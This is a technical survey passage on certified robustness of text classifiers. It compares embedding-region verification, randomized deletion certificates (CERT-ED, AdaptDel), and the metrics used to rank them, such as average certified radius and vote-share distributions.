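Suppose a verifier succeeds on three of four regions, the regions contain 40 of 100 test sentences, and one region contains five sentences of the wrong class. Verifiability is 75%, generalisability is 40% and embedding error is 25%. The five wrong sentences count only once because they are in the same region.

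### More sentences, fewer proofs

*NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024), a preprint of the same paper, reports the measurements in detail for two datasets. R-U-A-Robot has 6,800 sentences. Half of them, including some ambiguous cases, are questions that should prompt a chatbot to disclose what it is. The medical dataset has 2,917 questions, of which 1,417 ask for medical information.

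The table gives results for a classifier with ordinary training. A cube extends the same distance from the original vector in every coordinate. ERAN is a verifier that computes bounds and can fail to verify a safe region. Marabou is a complete verifier, so it can settle every case given enough time.

| Dataset and region | Average volume | Proven by ERAN | Proven by Marabou | Test variants inside |
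|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-U-A-Robot, cubes extending 0.005 | 10^-60 | 88.7% | not reported | 1.95% |
| R-U-A-Robot, cubes extending 0.05 | 10^-30 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 38.5% |
| R-U-A-Robot, boxes around word changes | 1.3 × 10^-30 | 1.8% | 11.7% | 47.7% |
| R-U-A-Robot, one box for the whole class | 7.6 × 10^-11 | 0.0% | not reported | 50.9% |
| Medical, cubes extending 0.005 | 10^-60 | 97.9% | not reported | 0.09% |
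| Medical, cubes extending 0.05 | 10^-30 | 5.0% | 38.0% | 28.5% |
| Medical, boxes around Polyjuice rewrites | 2.0 × 10^-28 | 50.1% | 61.6% | 28.7% |
| Medical, one box for the whole class | 2.6 × 10^-9 | 0.0% | not reported | 37.1% |

The smallest cubes are easy to verify but contain almost none of the test variants. On the medical data, they contained 10 of 11,209. Cubes ten times as wide contained 3,194, but ERAN could verify only 5% of these cubes. The larger cubes have 10^30 times the volume because they are ten times as wide in each of 30 dimensions.

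Boxes around actual variants did better than cubes of similar size. On R-U-A-Robot, the boxes around word changes had only 28% more volume than the larger cubes, but they contained more of the test variants, and Marabou verified more than six times as many boxes as cubes. So a region's shape matters as well as its volume. On the medical data, the boxes contained only 28 more variants than the larger cubes, so their advantage there was almost entirely in verification.

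### What better training and better verifiers add

Training on damaging points inside the regions made many more of them provable. The next table gives the percentage of regions that Marabou proved after each kind of training. Augmentation means adding the variants to the ordinary training data. "Matching boxes" are boxes of the same kind as those being verified.

| Regions verified | Ordinary training | Augmentation | Damaging points in cubes | Damaging points in matching boxes |
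|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-U-A-Robot, word changes | 11.7% | 11.3% | 41.9% | 45.1% |
| R-U-A-Robot, character changes | 4.9% | 8.5% | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Medical, character changes | 64.0% | 37.1% | 79.3% | 77.6% |
| Medical, Polyjuice rewrites | 61.6% | 38.2% | 66.2% | 82.2% |

Ordinary accuracy fell by only about a point for the classifiers trained on word changes and Polyjuice rewrites. Casadio and colleagues conclude that knowing the shape of the boxes was the key to successful training, which the results support most clearly for Polyjuice rewrites. For the other kinds of change, training on plain cubes produced most of the gain, and for character changes in medical questions it worked slightly better than the matching boxes.

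The choice of embedding can greatly change how many false alarms this training causes. In later experiments, the team mixed character changes, word changes and Vicuna rephrasings, and tried embeddings from GPT-based models. The boxes in these embeddings had more than 10^50 times the volume of the Sentence-BERT boxes. After training on boxes from the largest of these models, the R-U-A-Robot classifier caught 99.8% of the questions that require disclosure, but only 60.2% of the sentences it flagged were such questions, down from 96.7% before this training. If half of the test sentences were harmless, as in the full dataset, the trained classifier also flagged about two-thirds of the harmless ones. This is the excessive invariance that Tramèr and colleagues found in image classifiers.

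Some proofs failed because of the verifier. Given the same medical classifier and the same set of Polyjuice boxes, ERAN verified 57.4% of the boxes, Marabou 82.2%, and αβ-CROWN, which repeatedly splits a hard problem into easier cases, 88.4%. At least 31 points of ERAN's shortfall therefore came from loose bounds. Another verifier, CORA, verified 29.1% of the boxes, but 55.7% when the team replaced them with zonotopes, shapes whose slanted sides can fit the points more closely.

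ANTONIO, a Python library, makes such comparisons easier. It generates variants, embeds them, draws and refines the boxes, trains classifiers and writes the verification problems in standard formats. Users can replace any of these parts without changing the others. Casadio and colleagues built it partly so that verification competitions, which had mostly used images, could include language problems. However, ANTONIO can't determine whether the sentences in a region belong together.

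### How new are the sentences inside?

The generalisability figures in the first table count every region, whether or not a verifier proved it. On R-U-A-Robot, the boxes around word changes contained 47.7% of the test variants, but Marabou proved only 45.1% of those boxes, even after the best training. If the proven boxes contained a proportionate share of the variants, the proofs would cover about 21.5% of the test variants.

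The test variants were also closely related to the sentences that defined the boxes, because the team made both from the same original sentences. For R-U-A-Robot, they used the same six kinds of word change as well as five kinds of character change. Some variants may have been exact copies of sentences that defined the boxes, because changing the tense of a short question often has only one possible result. The test therefore measured how well the boxes covered further machine-made variants of known sentences, not how often a new user's wording would fall inside one.

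The later experiments are even less informative about new sentences. Casadio and colleagues report that the proven regions of their best model contained 9,530 R-U-A-Robot variants, or 21.65%, and 10,964 medical variants, or 70.6%. These percentages imply totals of about 44,000 and 15,500, which match the 44,013 and 15,530 variants of positive sentences listed in the preprint. The team used such variants to draw the regions, so the test sentences appear to be the same ones that defined the regions.

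A sentence that helps define a box is always inside it. If the test reused those sentences, it mostly measured how many boxes Marabou had proven. This would explain why the ratio of generalisability to verifiability was close to 1 (1.19 for R-U-A-Robot and 0.99 for the medical data).

A stricter test would take questions from people whose sentences were not used to build the regions. It would count the questions that fell inside a proven region and, separately, how many of those had the right label.

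### Do the variants keep their meaning?

A box built from a bad variant contains a wrong sentence from the start. Casadio and colleagues asked two annotators to judge, for 290 pairs of original and changed sentences, whether the meaning was the same, whether the changed sentence was grammatical and whether the original label was still correct. The table shows their answers about the label, and the remaining answers were "unsure".

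| Dataset and source of variants | Label correct (annotator 1 / 2) | Label wrong (annotator 1 / 2) |
|---|---|---|
| R-U-A-Robot, character and word rules | 88% / 85% | 1% / 5% |
| R-U-A-Robot, Vicuna | 78% / 70% | 20% / 24% |
| Medical, character and word rules | 90% / 98% | 0% / 0% |
| Medical, Vicuna | 88% / 74% | 4% / 0% |

Simple rules preserved the label more reliably than Vicuna did, although Vicuna's sentences were much more grammatical. In one failure, Vicuna turned "Hair loss!" into "Thy scalp doth reveal a lack of locks!", and in another it added a claim about low blood sugar to a question about headaches.

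An error rate of 20% is serious when one box contains several rephrasings. If each box contains five, and each rephrasing has an independent 20% chance of a wrong label, only 33% of boxes have no wrong labels. With a 24% chance, the share falls to 25%. The real share of error-free boxes could be higher, because errors may cluster in sentences that are hard to rephrase. The annotators also often disagreed about which labels had changed, with agreement of 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

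Similar meaning does not guarantee the same label. In one R-U-A-Robot sentence, a user asks a chatbot whether a computer's ability to feel emotions would make "you" a computer or a human. Vicuna changed "you" to "it", so the question was no longer about the chatbot. Both annotators rated the two sentences as very similar in meaning, but neither thought the label still applied.

The team also tried an automatic filter that keeps a variant only if the cosine similarity between its vector and the original's is above 0.6. With Sentence-BERT, the filter kept 99% of the word changes to positive R-U-A-Robot sentences but only 67% of Vicuna's rephrasings. With the largest GPT-based model, it kept 82% of the same rephrasings, so what the filter keeps depends on the choice of embedding, not on meaning alone.

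This filter can't detect the embedding's mistakes, because it measures similarity with the same vectors that define the box. If the embedding places a sentence with a different meaning close to the original, that sentence passes. Removing distant variants also makes the box smaller and easier to verify, whether or not those variants had changed the meaning.

Filtering slightly increased both verifiability and generalisability. Casadio and colleagues found the increase in generalisability somewhat unexpected, since smaller regions usually contain fewer sentences, and suggest that the boxes had become more precise. If generalisability counted variants in proven boxes, a simpler explanation is that Marabou proved more boxes, though each box may have lost some variants.

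They also measured how many words and phrases the variants shared with the originals. Low overlap doesn't imply a change of meaning, because a good rephrasing may use entirely different words.

### How many regions contain a wrong sentence?

To measure embedding error, the team generated variants of sentences from the opposite class and checked whether any fell inside the regions. At most 0.09% of the regions (about three of 3,400) contained one, and only on R-U-A-Robot. One of these variants was "You a liar", generated from a question that doesn't require the chatbot to disclose what it is.

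The low figure is consistent with the annotators' findings because the two checks count different mistakes. When Vicuna turns an identity question into an ordinary question, the new sentence helps define the box, so it lies inside. But the test for embedding error never includes that sentence, because it started as a variant of a positive one. Casadio and colleagues present embedding error as a check on both the embedding and the variants, but their calculation misses the bad variants used to build the boxes.

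The labels in the dataset can also distort the result. R-U-A-Robot labels the scrambled sentence "are robot you you a" negative because it is ungrammatical. The method's own word changes can turn "Are you a robot?" into nearly the same sentence, which then inherits a positive label. If one of these sentences falls inside the other's region, the labels may be wrong rather than the embedding.

An embedding error of zero covers only the sentences in the sample. On the medical data, the team generated about 12,700 variants of non-medical questions, and none fell inside a region. But these came from just over 1,000 original questions, and variants of the same question tend to have similar vectors. If each original counts as one independent draw, up to about 0.3% of such questions could still have variants in the regions, at 95% confidence. That limit applies only to questions drawn and altered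 in the same way, and an attacker searching for a wrong sentence could choose very different ones.

The verifier proves what label the network gives throughout the region, but the only evidence that the region's sentences share a meaning comes from sampling. Better variants, a more accurate embedding and closer-fitting boxes can make sentences with the wrong meaning rarer. They can't prove that every sentence inside has the right meaning, because no procedure can list every sentence in a region.

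### Linguistic phenomena instead of distance

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2022) want to define robustness without distance. They argue that researchers borrowed the small region around an input from work on images, where a small change in the numbers usually leaves the picture the same. In text, such a change often alters the meaning, as with "worthwhile" and "worthless". Their tests based on linguistic rules, such as negation, measure what they call semantic robustness.

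Casadio and colleagues take a step in this direction by generating variants with linguistic rules, but they then enclose the variants in a box and require one label throughout. The method therefore works only for rules that leave the correct label unchanged. They applied negation to R-U-A-Robot, where "Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot?" is still a question about identity. They did not apply it to the medical data, because changing "pain when straightening knee" to "no pain when straightening knee" makes the correct label unclear.

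A test of semantic robustness can include rules that change the correct label, such as negating a sentence. Verifying a box in embedding space requires the same label throughout, so it can't allow for this change when the box contains both a sentence and its negation.

Such a test can give a guarantee if the rule generates a finite number of sentences and the developer tests them all. For example, a template with 10 openings, 20 verb phrases and 50 nouns produces 10,000 questions. Running the complete system, including the language model that produces the vectors, on every question would establish which label it gives each one, without drawing a region. The guarantee would not cover a question outside the template, however close its vector was to the vector of a question inside it.

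## Which metrics compare certificates fairly?

Papers reduce thousands of certified radii to one or two numbers, and which method looks best can depend on the numbers chosen. The fairest comparison usually uses the whole curve of certified accuracy at every radius, provided the methods certify the same kind of change. Most other metrics either summarize this curve or add information it leaves out.

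In the table, c is 1 if the classifier labels a text correctly and 0 otherwise, R is the text's certified radius, n is its length in words and N is the number of test texts.

| Metric | Definition | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Σc / N, on unaltered texts | robustness |
| Certified accuracy at radius r | share of texts with c = 1 and R ≥ r | all other radii |
| Certified accuracy curve | certified accuracy at r = 0, 1, 2 and so on | what kinds of change the radius covers |
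| Median certified radius | middle value of c × R | how far the other radii are from the middle |
| Average certified radius | Σ(c × R) / N | how the radii are spread over the texts |
| Coefficient of variation | standard deviation of c × R, divided by its average | how large the radii are |
| Relative radius | R / n | how many words the attacker can change |
| Size of the covered set | number of texts in the perturbation set | whether anyone would write those texts |
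| Abstention rate | share of texts that get no label | whether the other labels are right |
| Cost | model runs, time, memory or tokens per text | how good the certificate is |

### One set of texts, two winners

Suppose two methods label the same five texts correctly. Method A certifies radii of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10 words, and method B certifies 1, 1, 2, 2 and 2.

| Metric | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
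| Certified accuracy at radius 1 | 20% | 100% |
| Certified accuracy at radius 2 | 20% | 60% |
| Certified accuracy at radius 3 | 20% | 0% |
| Median radius | 0 | 2 |
| Average radius | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Coefficient of variation | 2.0 | 0.31 |

A has the higher average because of a single text. Only the curve shows that B is better against an attacker who changes one or two words, and A is better against one who changes three to ten.

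For whole-number radii, the average is the sum of the certified accuracies at radius 1, 2, 3 and so on. A's sum is ten terms of 20%, and B's is 100% + 60%. A tenth certified word on one text therefore adds as much to the average as a first certified word on another.

The median is less sensitive to extreme values, but it can't rise any further once it reaches the largest radius a method can certify. In *CERT-ED*, that limit is six edits at a deletion rate of 90%, even when the votes are unanimous. The median was six on two of the paper's five datasets, so at least half of the texts in each had reached the limit, and a better base classifier could not have raised the median.

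The coefficient of variation can fall while the radii spread out, as long as their average rises by a larger percentage. Wang and colleagues interpret a lower coefficient as greater stability, but on SST-2 it falls from 1.12 for RanMASK to 1.00 for CluCERT while the standard deviation implied by the published averages rises from 1.39 to 1.58 words. A method that certified exactly one word on every text would have a coefficient of zero, the best possible value.

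None of these metrics can detect an unsound certificate. If a program returned every radius one word too high, as RanMASK's printed algorithm does, B's average would rise to 2.6 and its coefficient would fall to 0.19, and both changes would look like improvements.

### Wrong labels and abstentions

The usual formula for certified accuracy, which *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) also uses, requires the right label, so wrong labels and abstentions both lower the score. The formula in the CluCERT paper leaves out the label:

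CertAcc(δ) = (1/N) Σ 1[r ≥ δ]

Here 1[…] equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Taken literally, the formula would give the maximum score to a classifier that labelled every text positive. However, CluCERT's certification algorithm takes the true label as an input and searches for the largest radius at which that label beats all the others. A misclassified text would therefore normally get no positive radius. If the published results came from this algorithm, the two formulas should agree closely at radii of one word or more. A developer couldn't run the same algorithm on new texts, because their true labels are unknown.

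*Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025), which Wang and colleagues cite, defines an error rate instead. An input counts as an error if any change within the radius produces an output other than the true label. This rate is hard to compute directly, so the paper estimates it from certified radii.

Even the usual formula for certified accuracy can give a useless classifier a high score when one label is much more common than the others. If 90% of emails are legitimate, a filter that lets everything through has a certified accuracy of 90% at every radius the method can certify. A separate curve for each label would show 0% certified accuracy on spam.

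Leaving abstentions out of the average radius inflates it. Suppose a classifier certifies a radius of three words on each of two texts and abstains on three others. Its average radius is 1.2 if abstentions count as zero, but 3.0 if they are left out. CluCERT can abstain, whereas CERT-ED always returns its predicted label, with a radius of zero if its prediction and certification samples disagree.

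The score also depends on whether radii equal to the threshold count. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) counts only radii strictly above each value, rather than at or above it. This makes little difference when radii can take any value, but in the five-text example it would cut B's score at a radius of one word from 100% to 60%.

### How a constant classifier can have a large average radius

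Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, argue that researchers should stop using the average radius to evaluate smoothing. They studied images with Gaussian noise, for which the certified radius is

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the strength of the noise, p is the vote share, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area to its left. The radius is zero at a vote share of 50%, about σ at 84% and 2.3σ at 99%, and it has no upper limit as the share approaches 100%.

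Their main theorem concerns a classifier that gives every image the same label. With K labels, the most common one must be correct for at least 1/K of the images. The constant classifier always returns that label, so its votes are unanimous. When all k noisy copies agree, the lower confidence bound on the vote share is α^(1/k), where α is the permitted error rate. The average radius is therefore at least

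(σ/K) Φ⁻¹(α^(1/k))

As k increases, α^(1/k) approaches 1 and this value grows without limit. With enough copies, the constant classifier can reach any average radius.

The proof is valid, but its formula for the number of copies inverts a ratio. With two labels, σ = 1, an error rate of 0.1% and a target average of 2, the printed formula gives two copies, while the correct number is about 218,000.

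Because this growth is so slow, the theorem matters less in practice. With 100,000 copies, a common number for images, no radius can exceed 3.8σ. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten equally common classes, a constant classifier would have an average radius of about 0.19 at σ = 0.5. The simplest real method that Sun and colleagues tested reached 0.56.

When two labels are equally common, the constant classifier is a strong baseline. Sun and colleagues compared it with a classifier that gives the correct label 90% of the vote on every image, using σ = 1 and an error rate of 0.1%.

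| Noisy copies per image | Average radius, constant classifier | Average radius, 90% vote share |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking changes twice as the number of copies increases. Beyond 200 copies the constant classifier stays ahead, although it is wrong on half of the images.

It wins because the radius rises steeply near a unanimous vote. Raising the vote share from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.7σ, as much as raising it from 0% to 76%. Very close to 100%, the radius grows at a rate of more than 1,000σ per unit of vote share, compared with about 2.5σ at an even vote. Improving images that are already easy can therefore raise the average radius far more than correcting hard ones.

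### What the average rewarded in practice

Sun and colleagues reviewed 13 papers on smoothing published at leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten papers claimed the best results so far with their own models. Seven of those ten based the claim on the average radius and did not improve certified accuracy at every radius.

They then tested whether a method could win by concentrating on easy images. They started with Gaussian training, which adds noise to the training images, and made three changes. Partway through training, they discarded images with a low vote share. They showed the model the easiest remaining images more often, and they searched for noise that would still fool it on those images.

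The table gives results on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5. CAT-RS, the strongest earlier method by average radius, treats easy and hard images differently during training.

| Training method | Average radius | Certified accuracy at 0 | At 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

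Their method had the highest average at all three noise levels they tried on CIFAR-10. At σ = 0.5, it discarded 20% of the training images, and its clean accuracy was more than nine points below that of Gaussian training. On ImageNet, a version without the reweighting achieved 85% to 97% of the best earlier methods' gain over Gaussian training.

The earlier methods also favoured easy images. Sun and colleagues measured how strongly each image influenced the weights during training, counting an image as easy if its vote share was above 50%. Easy images had 0.45 times as much influence as hard ones under Gaussian training and 4.28 times as much under CAT-RS.

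The search for damaging noise lowered clean accuracy more than discarding hard images did. With only the discarding, clean accuracy at σ = 0.5 was 68.4%, almost the same as for Gaussian training, and certified accuracy was higher at every positive radius in the table. With only the search, clean accuracy fell to 63.4%. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that the field has made real progress at large radii. The average radius concealed the loss of accuracy at small radii that came with this progress.

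### Reporting the vote shares instead

Sun and colleagues recommend publishing the distribution of vote shares, measured with about 100,000 copies per image. The distribution gives the fraction of test images whose vote share is at least p, for every p from 0.5 to 1. If one model is ahead at every p, it is better however many copies a developer uses, but often neither model is. At σ = 0.5 and vote shares below 0.75, their own model was the worst of those they compared.

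A reader can use the distribution to calculate certified accuracy for a smaller sample without rerunning the model. For example, certifying a radius of 0.5 at σ = 1 with 100 copies and an error rate of 1% requires a vote share of about 0.81. The model reaches that share on 31.6% of CIFAR-10 images, which is therefore its expected certified accuracy.

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses the same distribution to estimate how far the average radius falls when the sample is smaller. It writes the average as

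∫ R(p) f(p) dp, from p = 0.5 to 1

where f(p) describes how common each vote share is and R(p) is the radius certified at that share with the chosen number of copies.

### Which of these problems affect text?

A text's radius is a whole number, and masking limits how large it can be. In the earlier example of a 20-word text with two visible words, the maximum is five words. At an error rate of 5%, 56 unanimous copies are enough to reach it. A constant classifier on such texts, with two equally common labels, has an average radius of 2.5 words. More copies can't increase this average, whereas the average for images can grow without limit.

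But the constant classifier can still score higher than a useful one. A classifier that gives the correct label 75% of the vote on every text is never wrong, but its average is 2.0 because it certifies two words each time.

The ranking can also still depend on the number of copies. Suppose the correct label has 80% of the vote on every text. With 1,000 copies, the cautious estimate is typically about 0.778, which certifies two words and puts the average below 2.5. With 10,000 copies, the estimate is about 0.793, which certifies three words and puts the average above 2.5.

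The extreme sensitivity to easy examples mostly disappears, because after the first certified word, each additional one requires eight to ten more points of vote share, even near 100%. However, a text adds nothing to the average if its correct label gets less than 60% of the vote. Raising that share from 30% to 55% would correct the prediction without changing the average, while raising another text's share from 86% to 87% would add a certified word.

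Vote-share distributions are useful for text too, but only for comparing methods that use the same noise, because the share needed for a given radius depends on the masking rate and can also depend on the length of the text and the runner-up's share. Shares that CluCERT computes after discarding copies are not comparable with unfiltered shares.

### Equal radii, different sets

A radius counts changes, so its meaning depends on which changes the certificate allows. If each of n words has k possible replacements, the number of altered texts within radius r is

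Σ C(n, i) × kⁱ, for i from 1 to r

The next table applies this to a 20-word text.

| Words changed, up to | 8 synonyms per word | Any word from a vocabulary of 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | about 600,000 |
| 2 | 12,320 | about 1.7 × 10¹¹ |
| 20 | about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | about 3.5 × 10⁸⁹ |

A certificate for one arbitrary replacement covers almost 50 times as many texts as a certificate for two synonyms.

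In *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues compare edit distance with Hamming distance by the size of the covered set, which they call certified cardinality. CERT-ED and RanMASK both had a median radius of two on AG News, but CERT-ED's median set was at least 2.5 times as large because it includes insertions and deletions. They count RanMASK's set exactly but use a lower bound for CERT-ED's, and they estimate that this bound is too low by about a factor of ten.

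A very large difference in set size can reflect only a few more edits. In *AdaptDel*, Huang and colleagues report a median set size up to 30 orders of magnitude larger than that of earlier certificates. With their vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each extra edit to a text of a few hundred words multiplies the set size by roughly a million or more, so 30 orders of magnitude amount to about five more edits. The paper also reports that the mean radius increased by just over 50% on average.

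Set size also depends on the assumed vocabulary, and nearly all the texts in the set are nonsense. Generalisability, the measure for embedding regions, avoids both problems by counting test sentences instead of every possible input, but it depends on which test sentences are chosen.

A larger set doesn't necessarily contain a smaller one. A synonym certificate for all 20 words covers far more texts than a certificate for three arbitrary replacements, but it excludes misspellings such as "w0rthwhile". *ANCER* (2021), which deals with continuous inputs, calls one certificate superior if its region contains the other's. It also compares regions by volume, converting the volume of a stretched region into a "proxy radius". A similar conversion would make the 20-word synonym certificate equivalent to between three and four arbitrary replacements.

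Dividing the radius by the length of the text creates other problems. An attacker who changes two words changes 10% of a 20-word sentence but less than 1% of a typical IMDB review. The result also depends on whether the length is measured before or after the text is shortened. If CluCERT shortened a 40-word text to ten words, a radius of two would be 20% of the shortened text but 5% of the original.

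The AdaptDel paper handles length better by dividing the test texts into four groups by length and plotting a separate curve for each. AdaptDel deletes a larger share of a text the longer the text is. On Yelp reviews, its advantage over a fixed deletion rate was modest in the two shortest groups and substantial in the longest, a difference that a single curve would have hidden.

### Cost

A large radius is less useful if few people have the computing power to calculate it. *RRISE* (2026) notes that the standard procedure for ImageNet uses up to 100,000 noisy copies per image, which takes more than 1,500 hours of GPU time for 50,000 images, or nearly two minutes per image. CERT-ED used 5,000 copies per text, 1,000 to choose the label and 4,000 to certify it.

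Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that papers rarely compare the resources that methods need. Running time alone would not be enough. Smoothing requires many runs of the model, but a developer can divide them among any number of machines that each have only enough memory for the model. Interval bound propagation typically needs one pass, but that pass takes a lot of time and memory. Cullen and colleagues suggest reporting the hardware, the time and how far the work can run in parallel. The verification competition VNN-COMP already compares running times under controlled conditions, but it doesn't include smoothing.

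Differences in running time can also distort tests against real attacks. In the CERT-ED experiments, each attack had ten minutes per text, and CERT-ED ran about three times as fast as RanMASK, so attacks could query it more often. On AG News, Clare, which can insert words as well as replace them, averaged 8,891 queries to CERT-ED and 4,253 to RanMASK. RanMASK was more accurate under this attack, at 77.3% compared with 67.9%, but it faced fewer than half as many queries.

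### What a good score means for security

Researchers calculate certified accuracy on test texts whose true labels they know. A deployed filter receives texts without labels, and some of them may already be attacks. If an attacker has edited a spam email until the filter labels it legitimate, the filter can certify that wrong label too. Cullen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a classifier that gives the same label 75% of the vote on every input. Because it certifies every input, its certificates can't be used to tell genuine inputs from attacks.

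They conclude that only the absence of a certificate gives a user reliable information at present. This is too strong if the attacker's limit is known. If an attacker can make at most three edits and the email that arrives has a certified radius of three, the filter must have given the original email the same label. The attack therefore didn't change the filter's answer, though that answer may still be wrong.

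In practice the limit is often unknown or larger than the radius. TextFooler changed roughly 13 words in a typical IMDB review, while the median certified radius in *CERT-ED* was two. The intrusion detection study reports that its certified radii of 0.05 and 0.15 don't fully cover an attack that shifts each feature of the network traffic by up to 0.05, because such an attack can move the input a total distance of 0.19 to 0.26.

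Cullen and colleagues add that a radius means little without information about the other inputs nearby. A radius of two could contain many ordinary inputs or none. For text, the smallest number of changes that alters the true label provides some of this information.

Certificates can also help an attacker by revealing where searching for a successful change would be futile. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. They consider the objection that partial protection is better than none, and reply that the word "guarantee" may lead developers to neglect other defences. The paper doesn't test this prediction.

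## How do published certificates compare?

Published certificates cannot be ranked in a single list because they cover different changes, use different units to count them, and come with different statistics. A fair comparison needs two methods run on the same texts with the same base model. Few pairs have been compared this way, and most of those involve random deletion.

### Random deletion: RS-Del and CERT-ED

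Huang, Marchant and four co-authors introduced random deletion in 2023 with RS-Del, a defence for malware detectors that choose between two labels. In *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues adapted it to text and to any number of labels, which required an upper limit on the runner-up's vote share as well as a lower limit on the winner's.

To make a noisy copy, the defender deletes each word independently with a fixed probability and joins up the rest. Suppose an attacker changes "I really like the movie" to "I truly like the movie". The longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order is "I like the movie". When the noise deletes "really" from the first text and "truly" from the second, both texts produce the same copies with the same probabilities, so the attacker can affect only the copies that keep the changed word. The argument also works for texts of different lengths.

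Some kinds of edit do more damage than others. Suppose the deletion rate is 90% and one of two labels wins with 95% of the vote.

| The attacker | Winner's guaranteed share after k edits | Largest k that keeps it above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| replaces k words | 0.95 − (1 − 0.9^k) | 5 |
| inserts k words | 0.95 × 0.9^k | 6 |
| removes k words | 1 − 0.05 / 0.9^k | 21 |

After insertions, the noise deletes all the new words in a fraction 0.9^k of the copies, and those copies vote as before. After removals, every copy of the shorter text is one that the original could also have produced. The attacker can therefore only concentrate the existing wrong votes, which make up 5% of the total. (The paper's own list of radii has insertion and removal the other way round, because it measures edits from the changed text back to the certified one.)

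Huang and colleagues prove that replacements are the worst case for any mixture of edits, so a certificate that covers replacements, insertions and removals has the same radius as one for replacements alone. Masking each word independently would give the same radius at the same vote share and noise rate. Randomly deleting words therefore extends the certificate to insertions and removals without reducing the radius, provided that the base classifier's vote share is as high as it would be with masking.

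Masking and deletion often affect the base classifier differently. A masked copy shows how many words are missing and where, while a copy with deletions shows neither. On AG News, at a noise rate of 90%, masking reached 92.4% accuracy and a median radius of four words, compared with 91.7% and three for deletion. Deletion did better on SatNews, a satire-detection dataset whose articles average 385 words, reaching 93.2% and a median of five, compared with 92.1% and four for masking. Huang and colleagues suggest that long runs of mask symbols confuse the model. Deletion also makes the copies shorter, which cut the time to certify an IMDB review from 13.3 seconds to 3.3.

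The deletion rate affects the radius much more than the choice between masking and deletion does. The next table gives results for CERT-ED on IMDB and on SpamAssassin, a collection of emails for spam detection. The ceiling is the largest radius the formula allows for a nearly unanimous vote.

| Deletion rate | Ceiling | IMDB accuracy | IMDB median radius | SpamAssassin accuracy | SpamAssassin median radius |
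|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 94.3% | 0 | 98.2% | 0 |
| 80% | 3 | 89.6% | 1 | 97.8% | 3 |
| 90% | 6 | 88.3% | 2 | 97.8% | 6 |
| 95% | 13 | 85.6% | 3 | 97.8% | 10 |
| 99% | 68 | 68.0% | 6 | 84.2% | 25 |

At a rate of 95%, an average email keeps about 11 of its 228 words, and the classifier is as accurate as it is at 80%. No median exceeds its ceiling, and both medians are zero at 50%, as the proof requires. RanMASK's published medians fail the equivalent check at a masking rate of 40%.

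### AdaptDel: a deletion rate that depends on length

One deletion rate can't suit both a 50-word review and a 500-word one. In *AdaptDel*, Huang and colleagues set the rate for a text of n words to

max(p, 1 − k/n)

where p is a minimum rate and k is roughly the number of words that an average text would keep at that rate. On IMDB, with p = 90%, k is 23. Reviews of up to about 230 words lose 90% of their words, while a 460-word review loses 95%. Every longer review keeps about 23 words on average.

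The proof becomes harder because inserting or removing a word changes the deletion rate, which changes the probability of every noisy copy. But the ratio of the new probability to the old depends only on how many words a copy keeps. The verifier can therefore sort the copies by length and greedily bound the worst case, as in the knapsack argument for random replacement. It repeats this for every combination of insertions, removals and replacements that adds up to the radius. These calculations take less than 5% of the running time, and labelling the copies takes the rest.

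With the same minimum rate of 90%, AdaptDel's average radius was larger than CERT-ED's on all four datasets, by 14% to 32%. On IMDB it rose from 2.35 to 2.86 words, while accuracy fell by 0.3 points. (The main results table puts the label "SpamAssassin" beside the IMDB figures, but the accuracies in a later table identify them.)

A second version, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and searches for the best number of words to keep in each group. For IMDB, the search took 12 hours on one graphics processor. The paper's headline claim, that the median certified set grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude, is based on comparing AdaptDel+ with CERT-ED at a deletion rate of 90%. But *CERT-ED* also reports results at 95% for the same datasets, with the same base model and number of samples. Each cell below gives accuracy and the median number of texts in the certified set.

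| Dataset | CERT-ED, 90% | CERT-ED, 95% | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin | 97.8%, 10^38.7 | 97.8%, 10^67.0 | 96.9%, 10^72.7 |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 98.3%, 10^37.9 | 96.1%, 10^61.4 | 95.1%, 10^66.9 |
| IMDB | 88.3%, 10^14.5 | 85.6%, 10^21.2 | 88.1%, 10^14.0 |

Compared with the 95% setting, the gain on the first two datasets shrinks to between five and six orders of magnitude, or about one extra edit, and accuracy is about one percentage point lower. Most of the reported gain therefore came from deleting more words, which is also possible with a fixed rate. AdaptDel+ still has the practical advantage of choosing the rates automatically.

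The classifiers with larger certificates did not resist actual attacks better. On 200 texts from each of three datasets, AdaptDel and CERT-ED were about equally accurate under five attacks.

### Text-CRS: four operations in embedding space

*Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) gives separate certificates for synonym replacement, reordering, insertion and deletion. It pads every text to a fixed length, turns the words into embeddings, and describes an attack as a combination of moving the embeddings to new positions and changing their values.

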